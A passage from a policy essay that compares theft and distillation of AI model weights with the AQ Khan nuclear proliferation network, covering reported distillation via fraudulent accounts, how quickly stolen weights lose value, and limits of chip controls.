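A developer can also get much of a model's ability without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. This method, called distillation, is common and legal in itself, and companies often use it on their own models. The Cipher Brief gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which transferred reasoning ability from its large R1 model to smaller ones. However, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing products.

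The Cipher Brief reports claims that DeepSeek also trained its V3 model on outputs from OpenAI's ChatGPT. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, partly through services that resell access. These resellers are probably the closest AI equivalent to the Khan network's intermediaries, since they connect a supplier to customers it would refuse.

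It is hard to tell how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Distillation is probably not enough on its own, because a company must already have capable researchers and a lot of computing power to turn millions of answers into a good model.

Kemp argues that many countries could build a simple centrifuge without stolen drawings, so protecting the drawings cannot prevent proliferation for long. Distillation supports a similar argument about weights, but it isn't really independent development, because the developer has to keep querying the original model. The countries Kemp studied did not need access to a URENCO machine. A developer that distils a model is more like the North Korean engineers who spent years beside Khan's workshops and learned from what they saw. Training a model from scratch with published methods would be a closer match for Kemp's cases.

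Because of that dependence, the original developer can respond by closing accounts or changing what its models reveal. These defences can fail. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that security researchers found a flaw at OpenAI that could have made distillation cheaper.

Distillation reduces the value of guarding the weights of a model that anyone can use online, at least against a rival that wants only the model's abilities. It is much less useful to a rival that wants an unreleased model, because outsiders cannot query it. Protecting the weights therefore matters most for unreleased models. The Cipher Brief warns that a thief who got one could also distil it into smaller models that are cheaper to run.

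### Where the comparison breaks

A file of model weights has more in common with the Khan network's centrifuge drawings than with uranium. *Weights Proliferation* (2026), an essay on the governance of computing power, rejects the comparison with nuclear inspections. It argues that enriched uranium is a physical quantity that inspectors can account for, while weights are information that anyone can copy at no extra cost. The essay is right about uranium, but the network also dealt in drawings, which are information too, and the Swiss government could not be sure it had destroyed every copy of the Tinner files.

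The larger difference is what a thief can do with the copy. Clary, quoted in FAS's *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*, writes that Khan's trade put all the keys to a nuclear weapon outside state control for the first time: the supplier networks, the material, the enrichment technology and the warhead designs. Someone with stolen weights needs only fairly standard software and chips, which can be rented, to use them. The table compares centrifuge drawings with model weights and training methods.

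| | Centrifuge drawings | Weights file | AI training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| What else the thief needs | Workshops, special materials, skilled staff and uranium | Chips, power and software | Chips, data and researchers |
| Time until they are useful | About nine years to a bomb's worth of HEU in Pakistan; 19 years to a cascade in Iran | Probably days or weeks | Probably months |
| Cost of another copy | Low | Almost nothing | Sometimes only a conversation |
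| How long they stay useful | Decades | A few years at most for a competitor | Until better methods replace them |
| What an outsider might notice | Orders for parts and materials | Perhaps the transfer itself | Staff moving to a rival |

A lack of tacit knowledge slowed every customer of the Khan network, but it would hardly slow someone running a stolen model. With the weights, the thief gets a model that can already do the work its developer trained it to do. The thief would need experts to improve the model or to train its successor, and stolen methods would help with that work.

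Weights lose value much faster than centrifuge designs. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, the computing needed falls to an eighth in two years, so a model that cost $200 million to train could be matched for about $25 million, even if chips became no cheaper. Iran, by contrast, was still enriching uranium in 2025 with machines descended from a design of the early 1970s.

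Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, draws a broader conclusion from these falling costs in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025). She argues that dangerous abilities will spread whatever governments do, and that governments should use the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability to prepare defences. Kemp made a similar argument about centrifuges, but he had in mind states with years of work ahead of them. Toner's interval might be a year or two, and a theft could end it at once.

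A model can become commercially obsolete and still be dangerous. If it can find serious flaws in widely used software, a thief could do a great deal of harm in the first few weeks after stealing it, before anyone fixes those flaws. The developer is also least likely to know about the theft during those weeks.

Governments had years to notice Khan's customers because Iran and Libya had to keep buying parts. A state with stolen weights would not have to buy anything that identified the theft. Libya could also eventually surrender its crates of parts, but a state that handed back stolen weights could not show that it had kept no copy. Chip controls would still limit how many copies the state could run, which matters if it wants to serve millions of users or run large teams of AI agents. They would do little to stop China from running a few copies, because it already has data centres and makes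 chips of its own.
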